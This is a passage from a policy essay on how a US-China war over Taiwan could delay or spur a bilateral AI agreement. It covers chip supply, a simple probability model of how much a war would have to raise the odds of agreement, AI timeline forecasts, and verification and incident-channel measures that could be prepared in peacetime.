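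The war could well be long. Strategic Analysis' *What a Taiwan war would mean* summarises an assessment by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, which found that China plans for a quick victory and the United States for a longer fight. If the American plan works, the fighting will go on for some time. Stares and Sacks expect such a war to spread almost at once to Japan and probably to the Philippines, so afterwards an American president would have to consider angry allies as well as angry voters. They also expect early attacks on satellites and command networks, which would make the AI incident channel harder to use.

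A long war might also become nuclear. A tabletop exercise by the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, suggested that intense fighting over Taiwan would put strong pressure on the combatants to use nuclear weapons in the region. A nuclear exchange might stay limited, but it could also drag on with neither side winning. The survivors would have been through something more frightening than the Cuban missile crisis. They would probably want agreements on nuclear weapons first, and on AI only if they thought it had helped cause the disaster.

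### Who wins

If China conquered Taiwan, it would largely lose its reason for most of its past suspensions of contact, because the United States could no longer sell arms to a government in Taipei and American politicians could no longer visit one. Beijing would want relief from sanctions and might offer AI talks to help restore normal relations. But Washington would probably refuse for years, because talks would look like acceptance of the conquest, and it would have a new reason to build military AI faster. Chinese leaders would also be busy governing the island. *After the Invasion* (Blanchette and McGregor, 2026) describes how scholars in the Chinese city of Xiamen urged Beijing in 2024 to set up a shadow government for Taiwan on the mainland to prepare for a takeover.

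CSIS warns that a Chinese defeat might destabilise Communist Party rule, and Asia Society's *The Stakes* argues that it would threaten Xi's survival as leader. Under Vaynman's theory, a new leader might improve the odds of an agreement, because China would be harder to read and an intrusive agreement more worth the risk. However, in the German Marshall Fund study's failed invasion scenario, the army backs a rival civilian leader, or even stages a coup to restore national pride. Someone who came to power that way would be unlikely to admit American inspectors.

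Xi might also survive and become more dangerous. Wuthnow (2024), in *China's Forever War*, expects Chinese leaders to take more risks if they face removal, and thinks Beijing would learn from a failed invasion, rebuild and perhaps try again. In a chapter of the study by Greitens and colleagues, Wuthnow estimates that losses of ships and transport aircraft would prevent another landing for two or three years. Both countries would spend that time rearming, and neither would want to limit a technology that might decide the next battle. Wuthnow advises the United States to restore deterrence without threatening the Chinese leadership's survival. An AI agreement would also have to avoid threatening it, for example by giving Chinese inspectors the same access in Virginia that American inspectors had in Inner Mongolia.

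A stalemate looks better for negotiation, because neither government could ignore the other and a ceasefire would require their officials to meet. Cancian concludes from more than 70 war games in three projects that total victory is unachievable when both countries have secure homelands and nuclear weapons. He therefore recommends preparing offers that would let Beijing declare victory and lift a blockade without winning major concessions. The two sides could add a clause on AI weapons to a ceasefire. But a stalemate can also become entrenched, as it did after the Korean War, and China could keep up a partial blockade for years.

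The United States might also stay out of the war. When a reporter asked Trump in May 2026 whether he would defend Taiwan, he replied that only he knew. He also complained about having to "travel 9,500 miles to fight a war", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy*. A survey described in Kavanagh (2025), *Will the U.S. go to war over Taiwan?*, found that experts disagree about what Washington would do. In the CSIS games, Taiwan could not break a military blockade alone. Chinese submarines and mines sank 40 percent of the ships heading for the island even when Taiwan did everything it could and received American munitions.

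If American forces stayed out of the war, there would be no American dead and American sanctions would probably be milder, so AI talks might resume sooner than after any other outcome. But the war would do little to make an agreement more likely than it was in peacetime. American leaders would not have lived through a near miss, and Chinese leaders might conclude that threats had kept the United States away. If Chinese drones had performed well against Taiwan, the American military would study them and build its own.

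### What happens to Taiwan's chip plants

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, largely in Taiwan. A war could stop its plants without hitting them. In the CSIS blockade games, Taiwan ran out of natural gas in about ten days. If no ships got through, electricity production fell to 20 percent of normal by the ninth week, enough only for emergency services. If China captured the plants undamaged, it would still need foreign equipment, materials and software to keep them running.

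A chip shortage could make an agreement easier to reach, because AI development would slow down, giving diplomats more time, and inspectors would have fewer new chips to track. But *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving AI models under a cap on computing power, and the same would be true in a shortage. Each remaining chip would also be worth more, so both militaries would have a stronger reason to hide chips from inspectors.

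The shortage could also change which country leads in AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has 10 million advanced chips and China has 2 million. In peacetime the United States adds 5 million a year, mostly from Taiwan, and China adds 1 million from its own plants, so the American lead stays at five to one. If a war cuts American supply to 1 million a year and leaves Chinese supply unchanged, after three years the United States has 13 million chips and China has 5 million, a lead of 2.6 to one. Washington might then want a limit while it was still ahead, and Beijing would have reason to wait.

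If American strikes also stopped China's chip production, the lead would grow to 6.5 to one. Beijing would then want limits, and Washington could refuse them for the reason Trump gave in September. The current gap is narrow enough to shift quickly. Finke relies on an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A chip shortage would be most likely to help agreement if it hurt both countries about equally and both believed the figures.

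### How much a war would have to help

A war that interrupts talks must make agreement more likely afterwards just to make up for the lost time. Let p be the chance in each peacetime year that the two governments reach a particular agreement. Over H years, the chance that they reach it is

1 − (1 − p)^H.

Suppose a war blocks talks for the first T of those years, and let q be the yearly chance once talks resume. The chance of agreement is then 1 − (1 − q)^(H − T). For the war to have raised the overall odds, this must be the larger of the two, which means that

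q > 1 − (1 − p)^(H/(H − T)).

The table applies this formula to a period of five years. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Yearly chance in peace | Chance over five peaceful years | Yearly chance needed after a one-year freeze | After a two-year freeze | After a four-year freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.6% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 41% | 12% | 16% | 41% |
| 30% | 83% | 36% | 45% | 83% |

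If the chance of an agreement in peacetime is 10 percent a year, it would have to rise to about 16 percent a year after a two-year freeze in talks, or about 41 percent after a four-year freeze, to give the same overall odds over five years. After a standoff that stopped talks for six months, the yearly chance would have to rise only a little. After a long war followed by years of sanctions, the two governments would have to be several times as likely to agree as they were in peacetime.

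The 2 percent row could stand for verified limits on training. After a two-year freeze, the yearly chance would have to rise by about two-thirds, to 3.3 percent, to make up for the lost time. That is still low, and a war that badly frightened a leader might raise the chance that much. But a war that made data centres targets would probably lower it. For an alert line, even 30 percent may be too low because the governments have already agreed to build one, so a war could do little to improve the odds.

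The calculation favors the catalyst thesis by assuming that the higher chance lasts for every remaining year, whereas Kingdon found that policy windows soon close. If talks resumed after a two-year freeze and the chance rose for only one year before falling back to 10 percent, it would have to reach about 27 percent in that year to make up for the freeze. But the calculation also works against the thesis by leaving out agreements that enemies may reach while they are still fighting, such as a rule about drones in a ceasefire.

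### How much time AI progress leaves

Five years may be too long a period to consider. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gives new estimates from the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. The forecasters all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They use the term roughly to mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past.

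If a war began in January 2027 and stopped talks for two years, they would resume in January 2029, probably after both milestones. Even a 15-month break, about as long as Beijing suspended military talks after Pelosi's visit, would last until April 2028. By then, it would be too late for a training limit meant to keep companies from building such systems. An alert line would still be useful, as would rules for military AI, which might matter more as the systems became more capable.

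The group's earlier forecast was slower. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that AI was advancing at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario "AI 2027". At that rate, the advance from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and they expected slower growth in computing power to delay it further. Both have since moved their forecasts earlier. Even on the slower forecast, though, a two-year freeze from January 2027 would use up most of the available time.

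A sceptic who trusts none of these methods might assume that ten years remain. If the peacetime chance of an agreement is 10 percent a year, the chance after a two-year freeze would have to be only about 12 percent a year to make up for the lost time. If only two years remain, the chance after a one-year freeze would have to be 19 percent, and a two-year freeze would leave no time for an agreement. The catalyst thesis is therefore easiest to defend for people who expect AI to advance slowly. War could also move the deadline, since chip losses would delay new models while military spending might bring them forward.

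### What the two governments could prepare in peacetime

Work on an AI agreement before a war could shorten the time between a ceasefire and the signing. It would also make an agreement more likely if no war came, so neither government would have to expect a war to find the work worthwhile. Cancian recommends that Washington and Taipei work out in advance what to offer Beijing to end a blockade, and American officials could include a short draft agreement on autonomous weapons and AI incidents in those offers.

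A training limit would take longer to draft, but some of the design work has been done. In 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed capping the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model, and Finke suggests relaxing that cap in stages. The original cap would stay in place for a fixed period while a new organisation, set up at the start, worked out the conditions under which developers could safely exceed it. Governments would raise the cap as developers met those conditions. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

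A fixed period might suit two governments that had just fought, because neither would have to trust the other indefinitely. But it would also let companies prepare for a rush when the limit expired, as Finke acknowledges. The plan has a more serious weakness after a war, because Finke assumes that countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations, and notes that reputation matters more to countries that gain from trading with each other. If sanctions had already cut most trade between the United States and China, either would lose less by violating the agreement, so it would depend more on verification.

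Verification methods therefore need testing before a war. Some proposals would give each country a digital key that the other's AI infrastructure needs to run, so that either could halt the other's development by withholding its key. Neither military would accept such a system straight after a war without knowing what it revealed or whether an enemy could misuse it. American and Chinese engineers could try it now on a few hundred chips in a civilian data centre. They could also test whether they can confirm a chip count without learning the details that make inspection dangerous in Coe and Vaynman's model.

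The AI incident channel needs a written wartime role most urgently, because people might have to use it on the first day of fighting. The two governments could agree that suspending the AI dialogue would not close the channel, and name duty officers who can reach military commanders at any hour. They could also arrange a backup route through a third country in case attacks cut satellites and cables, and send weekly test messages so that both sides would notice if the channel went silent. Beijing might object to a channel it could not suspend, since it has often withheld contact to show displeasure over Taiwan. It would be more likely to accept one that carried only technical warnings and required no meetings.
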